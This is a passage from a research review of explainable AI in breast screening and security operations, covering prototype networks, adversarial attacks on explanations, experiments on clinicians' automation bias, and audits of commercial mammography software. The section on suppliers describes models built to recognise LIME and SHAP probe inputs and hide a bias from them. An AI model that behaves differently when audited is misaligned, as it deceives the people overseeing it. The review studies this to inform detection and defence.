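If post-hoc explanations are easy to disturb, a hospital might prefer a classifier whose steps people can follow. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) presents one for breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. A detector first marks possible lesions. A prototype network then compares parts of each lesion with prototypes, which are typical parts it learned from earlier cases, and adds up the similarities for each class. The network can show the radiologist which part of the lesion resembles which earlier case.

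The detector found 76% of lesions, and the prototype network classified 70% correctly as benign or cancerous. Since 62% of the scans in the dataset were benign, calling everything benign would have been nearly as accurate. The dataset had only 200 scans from 101 patients, so the result is weak evidence of what such networks could do with more data. Berti and colleagues cite two related models that matched or beat conventional ones on mammograms. The loss of accuracy may therefore be avoidable in breast imaging, although XSEC and MARS both gave up some accuracy for readable decisions in security.

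However, only the second stage of Berti's system is interpretable. The detector that selects regions to examine is an ordinary network, and when it misses a lesion, the radiologist gets no explanation.

Prototypes can mislead too, as Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) and Baniecki and Biecek (2025) have warned. The network compares numbers computed from two image patches, while the radiologist compares the patches themselves. Two patches from the same scanner might match because of their grain, but a radiologist who saw two lumps side by side would naturally assume they matched because of their shape. The display is faithful in that the similarity did affect the score, but the radiologist can still be wrong about what was similar.

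A prototype display can also change while the classification stays the same. Suppose a lesion has similarities of 3 and 1 to two cancer prototypes, A and B, and a total of 3 to the benign ones. The network classifies it as cancer by 4 to 3, and the radiologist sees case A as the main reason. If a small change to the image swaps the similarities to 1 and 3, the result is still cancer by 4 to 3, but she now sees case B as the main reason. An explanation can therefore be unstable even when it is part of the decision. Each network has to be tested to find out whether someone could cause such a swap, as with saliency maps.

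### Detecting a tampered image

A hospital could try to detect altered images instead of making explanations harder to alter. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to an image and measures how far the classifier's output moves. The output for a genuine image usually moves little. An alteration designed to reverse the classification depends on a precise pattern, which the noise disrupts, so the output moves back towards its value for the unaltered image. The detector raises an alarm if the movement exceeds two standard deviations of the movement measured for genuine images.

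Across chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, the method caught 94.8% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of genuine images. These figures leave out attacks that failed to change the classification. In one chest X-ray test that included failed attacks, the method caught 86.1%.

The method monitors the classifier's output, which attacks on explanations barely change, so it would probably miss most of them. A detector could apply the same idea to explanation maps by comparing each map before and after smoothing, since smoothing restored the original maps in Dombrowski's first test. But ordinary maps also change when smoothed, so there could be many false alarms. Even a 3% false-alarm rate would mean 300 warnings for every 10,000 genuine images, and almost no one would take the warnings seriously if real tampering were rare.

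Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can design an attack around their method because noise destroys information, but they do not test this. An attacker could include random noise when searching for an attack and keep only changes that still work despite the noise, much as Dombrowski's team attacked smoothed maps.

Checking that an image exactly matches an untouched copy from the scanner is simpler and would reveal any change, whatever its purpose. A security centre can't check a malicious file this way because it has no untouched copy to compare it with.

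### When the supplier is the opponent

Attribution training and smoothing both depend on the model's builder wanting honest explanations. None of the defences so far would stop a supplier who wants to hide a model's real behaviour.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, studied models built to fool LIME and SHAP. Such a model can contain a detector that recognises the artificial inputs these methods use. The model then gives harmless outputs for those inputs but applies the supplier's intended bias to real people or files. In tests on criminal records, SHAP started to give misleading explanations when the detector was still fairly poor, and its explanations got steadily worse as the detector improved. LIME did not fail until the detector was better, and then it failed abruptly.

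Chauhan's team multiplied the LIME and SHAP values for each feature. The combination kept finding the hidden bias until the detector reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of about 0.75, and then gradually became less effective. This gain was shown only for detectors built against LIME or SHAP alone, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one against the combination. Multiplication also has an obvious weakness, because a supplier who gets either value down to zero makes the combined value zero.

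Adding more explanation methods does not remove the artificial queries that the dishonest model detects. A buyer can instead compare the model's outputs for complete, realistic cases that differ in one respect, such as the man and woman with the same income and tax in the bank example. Such cases are hard for the detector to distinguish from ordinary ones, but the buyer has to know which difference to test.

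## Experiments and interviews with clinicians and security analysts

Even a faithful, unaltered explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. The main hope is that a doctor who sees why a model reached a wrong answer will reject that answer. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians a model that makes mistakes and comparing clinicians who see its explanations with clinicians who don't.

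### A biased model, with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

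Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the model's predictions and 226 to see predictions with image-based explanations. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a systematically biased model for the other three. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
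|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The 4.4-point gain is relative to clinicians working alone. Clinicians who saw the standard model's predictions without explanations had already gained 2.9 points, so the explanations account for only 1.5.

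With the biased model, adding explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have reduced accuracy slightly or recovered almost two thirds of the lost accuracy, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of it.

Few other studies have tested explanations as a safeguard. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

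Two of the studies found harm. In one, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, whichever explanation format they saw, even on cases it had misclassified. In the other, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, starting with its confidence and then adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the more detailed displays than with the simplest one, and their trust in the model hardly changed.

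The review omits some of the best evidence, including Jabbour's experiment and the large randomised experiment with radiologists described below, and says that research on clinical explanations has no randomised controlled trials. Most of the studies it includes are small, with a median of ten evaluators, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

### Following a wrong suggestion

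The drop of 11.3 points in Jabbour's experiment is an example of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammography, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

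| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect might be smaller in a clinic, where radiologists would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

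*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience made an even bigger difference. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without a mark, but in only 7 of 30 when the software wrongly marked a normal blood vessel. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. A mark in the wrong place can therefore change a reader's judgement, although here the software was also wrong that an aneurysm was present.

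In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations make radiologists stop and think before they follow a wrong suggestion. They gave radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions on mammograms, with no, partial or extensive explanatory information. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less reliant on incorrect suggestions.

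The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment doesn't fill the gap that Pesapane's review found in mammography, where nobody had tested computed explanations on readers. But it does suggest that a better attribution method alone would not prevent automation bias. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) found a possible reason when they tracked physicians' eye movements. The physicians didn't pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

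The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit required people to compare alternatives. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the system. These results are promising, but the groups were very small.

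Ud Din and colleagues cite a larger experiment, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), as the strongest evidence for example-based explanations. Its 118 participants preferred images edited to change the model's answer over LIME and LRP maps. However, the participants were not medical experts, and the measured benefits were in understanding, trust and satisfaction, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a radiologist would catch more errors.

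### Experiments in which heatmaps helped

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest radiographs, seven of which showed at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The team ran a parallel experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them faulty.

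| Result | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lesions or defects found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

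Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of images with a lesion or defect that people identify and the percentage of normal images that they clear. The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 8.3. The heatmaps didn't slow them down, and both groups averaged between 10 and 11 seconds per image.

Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from normal images. Those without heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, which means they cleared 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8% of the normal images. Those with heatmaps cleared 77.2%, so they each raised about four fewer false alarms over the 43 normal images. Breast screening would benefit from a similar improvement, since most women it recalls don't have cancer.

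The heatmaps did not help the radiologists catch the model's errors. Those who saw heatmaps overruled 50.8% of its wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't. The difference could easily be chance, because the model got only five images wrong, judging by its accuracy figures. Still, Senoner and colleagues go too far when they attribute their overall results partly to people overruling more wrong outputs, because that happened only in the factory.

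The factory task may have suited heatmaps better because workers could check the marked spot. If the heatmap highlights an empty space on a circuit board, a worker can see that a component is missing. A radiologist may look at a marked shadow on a lung and still not know whether it is a lesion. This fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check.

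Explanations can also give the doctor something more specific to check than a highlighted area. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) describe their system, which explains its diagnoses of skin lesions in terms dermatologists use. They object that an ordinary heatmap shows which area of the image influenced the diagnosis, but not whether the model relied on a suspicious feature there or only on a surgical skin mark.

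The explanations closely matched dermatologists' own. Compared with AI that gave no explanations, they also significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system. Greater confidence helps patients only if the diagnosis is right. A later prospective study of melanoma diagnosis puts the number of participating clinicians at 116.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study in which 76 dermatologists each assessed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI alone. If half the images were melanomas, that is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The dermatologists' eyes also stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system. The physicians in Nagendran's study didn't look harder, possibly because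 they hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

### Why the results differ

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of experiments in several medical fields, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The results differ partly because of how the researchers set up their experiments.

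Many studies compare people who have both AI and explanations with people who have neither. In an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6.0-point gain, and the 0.8 points added with the map were not statistically significant.

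Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless use the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of how explanations improve decisions. They count such improvements in 23 of 34 studies, which probably overstates the effect of explanations, since some or all of the benefit in some of these studies may come from the AI's prediction.

The model's accuracy also matters. In Senoner's medical experiment, heatmaps made radiologists 9.7 points more likely to follow a correct output and 6.9 points less likely to overrule a wrong one. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, the change in plain accuracy (the share of all images judged correctly) is

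gain = 9.7 × p − 6.9 × (1 − p)

| Share of the model's outputs that are correct | Effect of heatmaps on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 90% (as in Senoner's experiment) | +8.0 |
| 57% | +2.6 |
| 50% | +1.4 |
| 42% | 0 |
| 30% | −1.9 |

The gain at 90% is larger than the 4.7 points that Senoner and colleagues report because balanced accuracy gives the seven images with lesions as much weight as the 43 normal ones. The table shows that an explanation can help with a good model and do harm with a bad one, even if people respond to it the same way. It also shows why the choice of test cases matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it included only cases in which the advice was correct, so people who simply trusted the advice more would have looked more accurate.

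The calculation assumes that people follow the model at the same rate however bad it is, which is unlikely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 student and qualified radiographers a model that was right on only 12 of 21 limb X-ray examinations. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Heatmaps barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 52.2% to 52.8%.

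Differences in model accuracy also can't explain why adding explanations to the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by only 1.5 points in Jabbour's experiment. Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's clinicians trusted the explanations less because they had also seen biased ones. That is possible, but the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they were shown a biased model's predictions, so they had evidently not become very wary of that model.

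The difference between the tasks seems a better explanation. A lung lesion is in one place, so a heatmap can help a radiologist find it or reassure her that the model isn't responding to a faint shadow. Heart failure and pneumonia can affect large parts of the lungs, and Jabbour's clinicians also had to weigh symptoms and blood tests, which a heatmap of a radiograph doesn't cover. The neurosurgeons could presumably see the tumour already. They had to judge how aggressive it was, and a map of its location would not help them much with that.

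This account fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differed in their participants, models and displays. Expertise is less likely to explain the disagreement. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not far below the 7.7 points for factory workers. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement, since the radiologists' true gain in balanced accuracy could be as small as 1.1 points.

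If the task does matter, a heatmap may help a radiologist find a small tumour she has overlooked on a mammogram, but it may help less when she can already see a lump and has to decide whether it is benign. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* examined the second task, using breast findings that radiologists had rated as suspicious. A heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. A heatmap combined with the model's level of certainty improved it by 2.8 percentage points, but only four radiologists took part.

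### What interviews add

The radiologists in the BI-RADS 4 study said the heatmap was unhelpful because it mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they were looking at the features of the lesion. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this mismatch, which a developer could try to fix.

Interviews can also show what kinds of error people can notice. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists used software that works out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, so they could find mistakes about a particular lesion but not in how the software combined the lesions into a stage. They most trusted a second type, which followed the steps of clinical reasoning. They found a third, more abstract display of little use, but their confidence in the system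 fell when they detected errors in its overall decisions while using this display.

Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, asked medical professionals to rate explanations of pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers. The participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME for coherence and trust, though some doubted that it was usable in a clinic. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The study did not show participants wrong diagnoses, so it could not test whether Grad-CAM helps them reject one. Any survey of preferences carries a similar risk, because a hospital that chose the display its radiologists trusted most could miss one that is better at revealing errors.

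People are also poor judges of how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood explanations better than they did. An interviewer would have to test participants to correct for this. Experiments can include such a test, and can also isolate the effect of an explanation by randomly deciding who sees it.

Neither experiments nor interviews reliably predict what happens in a busy clinic. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate COVID-19 model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. They may have ignored the software or already agreed with it, and interviews could help to show which. Ud Din and colleagues also report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries improved significantly at three centres,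 so working conditions don't always cancel the benefit.

### Security analysts

In security, much less is known about how explanations affect decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the style of an AI assistant's explanations affected security analysts' workload, the accuracy of their decisions and how well their trust matched the assistant's reliability. This supports the second step of the argument about risk, that people use explanations to decide what to do.

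The paper recommends that designers aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust, which means showing analysts how uncertain the assistant is. For experienced analysts, it recommends explanations they can manipulate, such as counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the assistant to reach a different verdict. For example, an analyst could ask whether the assistant would still flag a file if the file had a valid signature, and then check the signature herself.

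It also recommends logging how analysts use explanations, which would make it easier to trace a wrongly dismissed attack to a misleading explanation.

Ndichu and colleagues write in their survey of alert screening that analysts may trust an opaque system too much, or distrust it and ignore good advice. Explanations could correct either tendency, but the most persistent obstacles to using them are practical. Explanations often don't fit into the tools analysts already use, they describe features instead of things analysts work with, and computing them can slow down a live investigation.

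Language models can help with the second obstacle by translating features into ordinary terms. Ndichu and colleagues describe PAIEL, a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model information about the network protocol and the circumstances of an event. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and more useful than those of the model without this information. Like the ratings of Grad-CAM, these judgements suggest that the explanations are plausible, but they do not show whether analysts catch more attacks.

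The medical results may not apply to security, partly because so many security alerts are false. In the calculation based on Senoner's radiologists, heatmaps reduced accuracy when fewer than 42% of the model's outputs were correct. If analysts responded to explanations in the same way, they would accept more false alerts and become less accurate in a centre where most alerts were false. But analysts who expect most alerts to be false may instead look to explanations mainly for reasons to dismiss them.

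However, analysts can check some explanations as easily as the factory workers did, because these explanations cite facts, such as whether a program has a valid signature or starts automatically with Windows. An experiment with such explanations might find larger benefits than those in radiology, if analysts had time to check them.

### A correct flag with a misleading explanation

The argument about altered explanations depends on what people do when the flag is right but the explanation misleads them. None of the experiments described here tests that case on its own. Jabbour's biased model changed the predictions as well as the explanations, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe no study in which researchers altered an explanation but kept a correct classification.

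The experiment with neurosurgeons comes fairly close to isolating the effect of an explanation, because the surgeons saw the model's prediction first and the map explaining it afterwards. When the map led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. An explanation can therefore lead someone to a wrong decision even when the prediction stays the same.

Such changes seem to have been rare, however. If all 35 surgeons graded all 25 scans, they made 875 decisions, and a gain of 0.8 points means seven more correct ones. If 69% of the changes were right and 31% wrong, that gain would take about 18 changes, or 2% of all decisions, with roughly 12 or 13 for the better and 5 or 6 for the worse. Some surgeons may also have changed their minds because they were looking at the scan again, and the model's prediction may have been wrong in some of these cases.

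Rainey and colleagues showed participants the heatmap before the model's prediction. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% among students and from 68.4% to 64.5% among qualified radiographers after they saw the heatmap. The overall fall was statistically significant. After participants saw the prediction, accuracy rose to 59.9% among students and 84.8% among radiographers. A heatmap can evidently mislead people who don't know the model's prediction.

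But on the examinations that the model classified correctly, average accuracy was 49.2% both before and after participants saw the heatmap. These results show no sign that ordinary heatmaps of correct classifications did harm overall. Many participants did the task on mobile phones, and their accuracy was close to chance.

In Senoner's study, radiologists without heatmaps found just as many lesions as those with them, which suggests that radiologists may not depend much on the heatmap when there is a lesion to find. Taking away a good heatmap seems not to have reduced the number of lesions found on these images, unless the heatmaps helped with lesions the model had flagged and hindered with those it had missed. A heatmap that points to healthy tissue could still be worse than none, because it gives the radiologist a reason to look away from the lesion.

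A direct experiment would be feasible. Researchers could take stored mammograms on which the software had correctly flagged a cancer. One group of readers would see accurate outlines, and another would see outlines around healthy tissue. Suppose 80% of decisions in the first group would be to recall the woman, compared with 70% in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

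7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² = 290 decisions

Decisions by the same reader tend to be alike, so the experiment would need more decisions than that. If each reader judged ten images and the correlation between a reader's decisions was 0.1, the number needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 550 in each group. That would take 55 readers per group, or 110 in total, close to the 113 that Senoner and colleagues had. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten would take about 415 readers, fewer than the 457 clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

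A third group with no outlines would show whether a misleading outline is worse than none. The researchers could also ask readers where they would direct the follow-up ultrasound, to learn whether those who recalled the woman would examine the wrong place. A security team could run the same experiment with stored alerts by changing the top features listed for files known to be malicious and recording which alerts analysts dismissed.

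## Products in use and what regulators require

Screening programmes already use this kind of software, although nobody has yet run that experiment. What readers see depends on the product their hospital bought, as does the kind of evidence that would show whether they can rely on it.

### What breast-screening software shows

*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) studied Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) studied another commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, and a model that the Norwegian Computing Center built with Norway's cancer registry. The table also includes Vara MG, from the German study, and Mia, from Aberdeen.

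| Software | Overall result | Marked region | Score for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | Score from 1 to 10 | Marks on suspicious areas | Likelihood of cancer, on request |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG | 0 to 100% for each breast | Heatmap marks if the breast scores 10% or more | Local risk score |
| Norwegian model | Score from 0 to 100 | Square in each view, usually with marks inside | Colour, from green to red |
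| Vara MG | "Normal" tag or an alert | With an alert only | None reported |
| Mia | Score from 0 to 1 | Up to three outlines per image | None reported |

A mark on a mammogram can be a post-hoc explanation of the score or a detection output, which predicts how likely a particular spot is to be cancer. In its clearance summaries, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes Transpara's regional scores as the likelihood of cancer in specific regions, so Transpara's marks are detection outputs. Lunit's local risk scores suggest that its marks are also detection outputs, even though they look like heatmaps.

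A detection output can also explain the overall score, but only if the software calculates that score from the regions. Suppose three regions score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.92, and the software reports the highest as the score for the whole examination. A mark on the third region is then a faithful explanation, because that region alone produced the 0.92. Now suppose the software averages the highest regional score, 0.40, with a separate score of 0.90 for the whole image, which might reflect breast density. The overall score is 0.65, but the marked region contributes only 0.20 of it. A reader who saw nothing wrong there would not know where the rest came from.

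The distinction is less clear for the Norwegian model. The title of Dahl and colleagues' *Two-stage mammography classification model using explainable-AI for ROI detection* (2023) indicates that the model uses an explanation method to find its regions of interest. If the second stage scores those regions, an explanation of one model becomes part of the input to another.

Vara MG tagged 56.7% of the examinations in the German study as normal without marking anything on them, so a reader who doubts such a tag has no particular spot to check. Where readers had the software's support, they or their colleagues still sent 8,032 of the examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference, and 20 of the women in those cases had cancer.

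### What MASAI and PRAIM measured

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial within Sweden's screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. The team randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software also helped them detect suspicious findings. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, the version that Koch and colleagues audited.

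| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* correctly reports the rate as about 12% lower, but the difference was roughly 82 women against 93 and could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger because that difference was statistically significant. The trial used one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so other programmes may get different results.

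The MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms, one with AI and one without. The groups differed both in how many radiologists read each case and in what the radiologists saw on screen, so the results don't show how much the AI's marks contributed. A third group with the same scores and division of work but no marks would have shown that. The trial does give some reassurance about the marks as those radiologists saw them, because any harm from the marks was too small to cancel the benefits of the other changes.

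PRAIM, the German study, is larger but was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted the figures. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before adjustment, recall was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment being right. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, found a difference of only 0.8%, which supports the adjustment.

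The 204 cancers found after readers accepted an alert made up 12% of all cancers in PRAIM's AI group. The other reader might have found some of them anyway. Readers also rejected 1,156 alerts, and it is not yet known how many of those women had cancer. According to CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, the researchers have left interval cancers for a later follow-up. Even then, PRAIM will measure only the combined effect of the tag, the alert and the suggested location.

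A trial in England could separate them and is large enough to do so. It covers nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How often the mark lies on the cancer

Three audits from BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme, compared AI marks with the places where doctors later confirmed cancer. Koch and colleagues selected cancers that Transpara had given its top score of 10. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covered cancers from examinations that both Lunit and the Norwegian model had ranked in the top 5%. Martiniussen and colleagues examined mammograms taken two and four years before diagnosis from women whose scores were in the top 10% both times.

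| Mammograms | Software | Mark on the cancer in at least one view | In both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Transpara | 126 of 126 (100%) | 79% |
| Cancers found at screening | Lunit | 119 of 120 (99%) | 96% |
| Cancers found at screening | Norwegian model | 119 of 120 (99%) | 98% |
| Screening before an interval cancer | Transpara | 93 of 120 (78%) | 22% |
| Two years before diagnosis | Lunit | 35 of 43 (81%) | 61% |
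| Two years before diagnosis | Norwegian model | 35 of 47 (75%) | 49% |
| Four years before diagnosis | Lunit | 26 of 43 (61%) | 42% |
| Four years before diagnosis | Norwegian model | 27 of 47 (57%) | 34% |

These results are far better than Grad-CAM's 41% in the laboratory test on mammograms, but the comparison favours the products. The audits left out cancers with low scores and counted a correct mark in either view as a success. The radiologists who judged the marks also knew where the cancer was. Still, when screening finds a cancer and the software gives it a high score, the mark is almost always in the right place.

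Interval cancers are harder for Transpara to find. Koch and colleagues drew theirs from a sample of 305, of which only 122 had scored 10. Transpara therefore gave the top score and marked the right spot in 93 of the 305, or 30%. In most of those 93, reviewers who knew the location saw either nothing suspicious there or only a vague sign that would probably not have led to a recall. Where reviewers did see a clear or significant sign, Transpara had marked it in 25 of 26 cases.

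Many of the 27 interval cancers with a mark elsewhere may be coincidences, although they look like correct flags with wrong explanations, the case that the argument about risk depends on. Koch and colleagues estimate that recalling every woman with a score of 10 would produce two to four times the current recall rate of about 3.2%, so between 6% and 13% of all women presumably get that score. At that rate, 20 to 39 of the 305 women would have scored 10 even if the score had nothing to do with their later cancer. In such a woman, the software may have marked a harmless spot that did produce the high score. The mark would then be faithful and the flag would be a false alarm, even though she later developed cancer elsewhere in the breast. The same could be true of many of the misplaced marks from four years before diagnosis.

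Marks on the mammograms of healthy women are also informative. *High risk score* includes 120 women with high scores from both models and no cancer in the following six years. About 70% of the marks lay on calcifications, and in all but one case per model, reviewers could see something at the marked spot, so they had something to check. They rated 56 of 60 examinations normal when they had earlier mammograms for comparison, but only 35 of 60 when they did not. Reviewers could use the marks to see where to look, but they needed earlier images to judge what they found, and Koch and colleagues call for software that can make that comparison itself.

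All three audits check whether the software's marks match the cancers' locations, but none tests whether the marked region accounts for the overall score. That would require replacing the region with normal tissue in the image and running the software again. Evaluations often don't check location either. For example, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* measured how well the scores identified cancers but did not compare the marks with the cancers' locations.

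### What security products show

Security products explain their alerts in several ways. Microsoft Defender, which monitors company computers, shows an alert with the chain of processes and events around it. CrowdStrike's Falcon, a competing product, labels many alerts with the attacker's technique. For some machine-learning detections, however, it reports only that the file met the model's high-confidence threshold for malware, which an analyst can't use to find a mistake.

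VirusTotal, a Google service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products, also offers Code Insight, a summary written by a language model. When Google introduced it in 2023, it said the model worked from the file's content, without access to the antivirus results. The summary is therefore a separate assessment of the file and cannot explain why any of the antivirus products flagged it.

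MITRE, an American non-profit, comes closest to testing such reasons independently. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and in its ATT&CK Evaluations it replays known attacks against commercial products. For each step of the attack, MITRE records whether the product only logged the activity, raised a general alert, or correctly named the attacker's aim or technique. This checks whether the stated reason fits the attack, but not whether that reason produced the alert. MITRE would still record a success if a product flagged a file because of an invalid signature and then attached the right technique from a lookup table.

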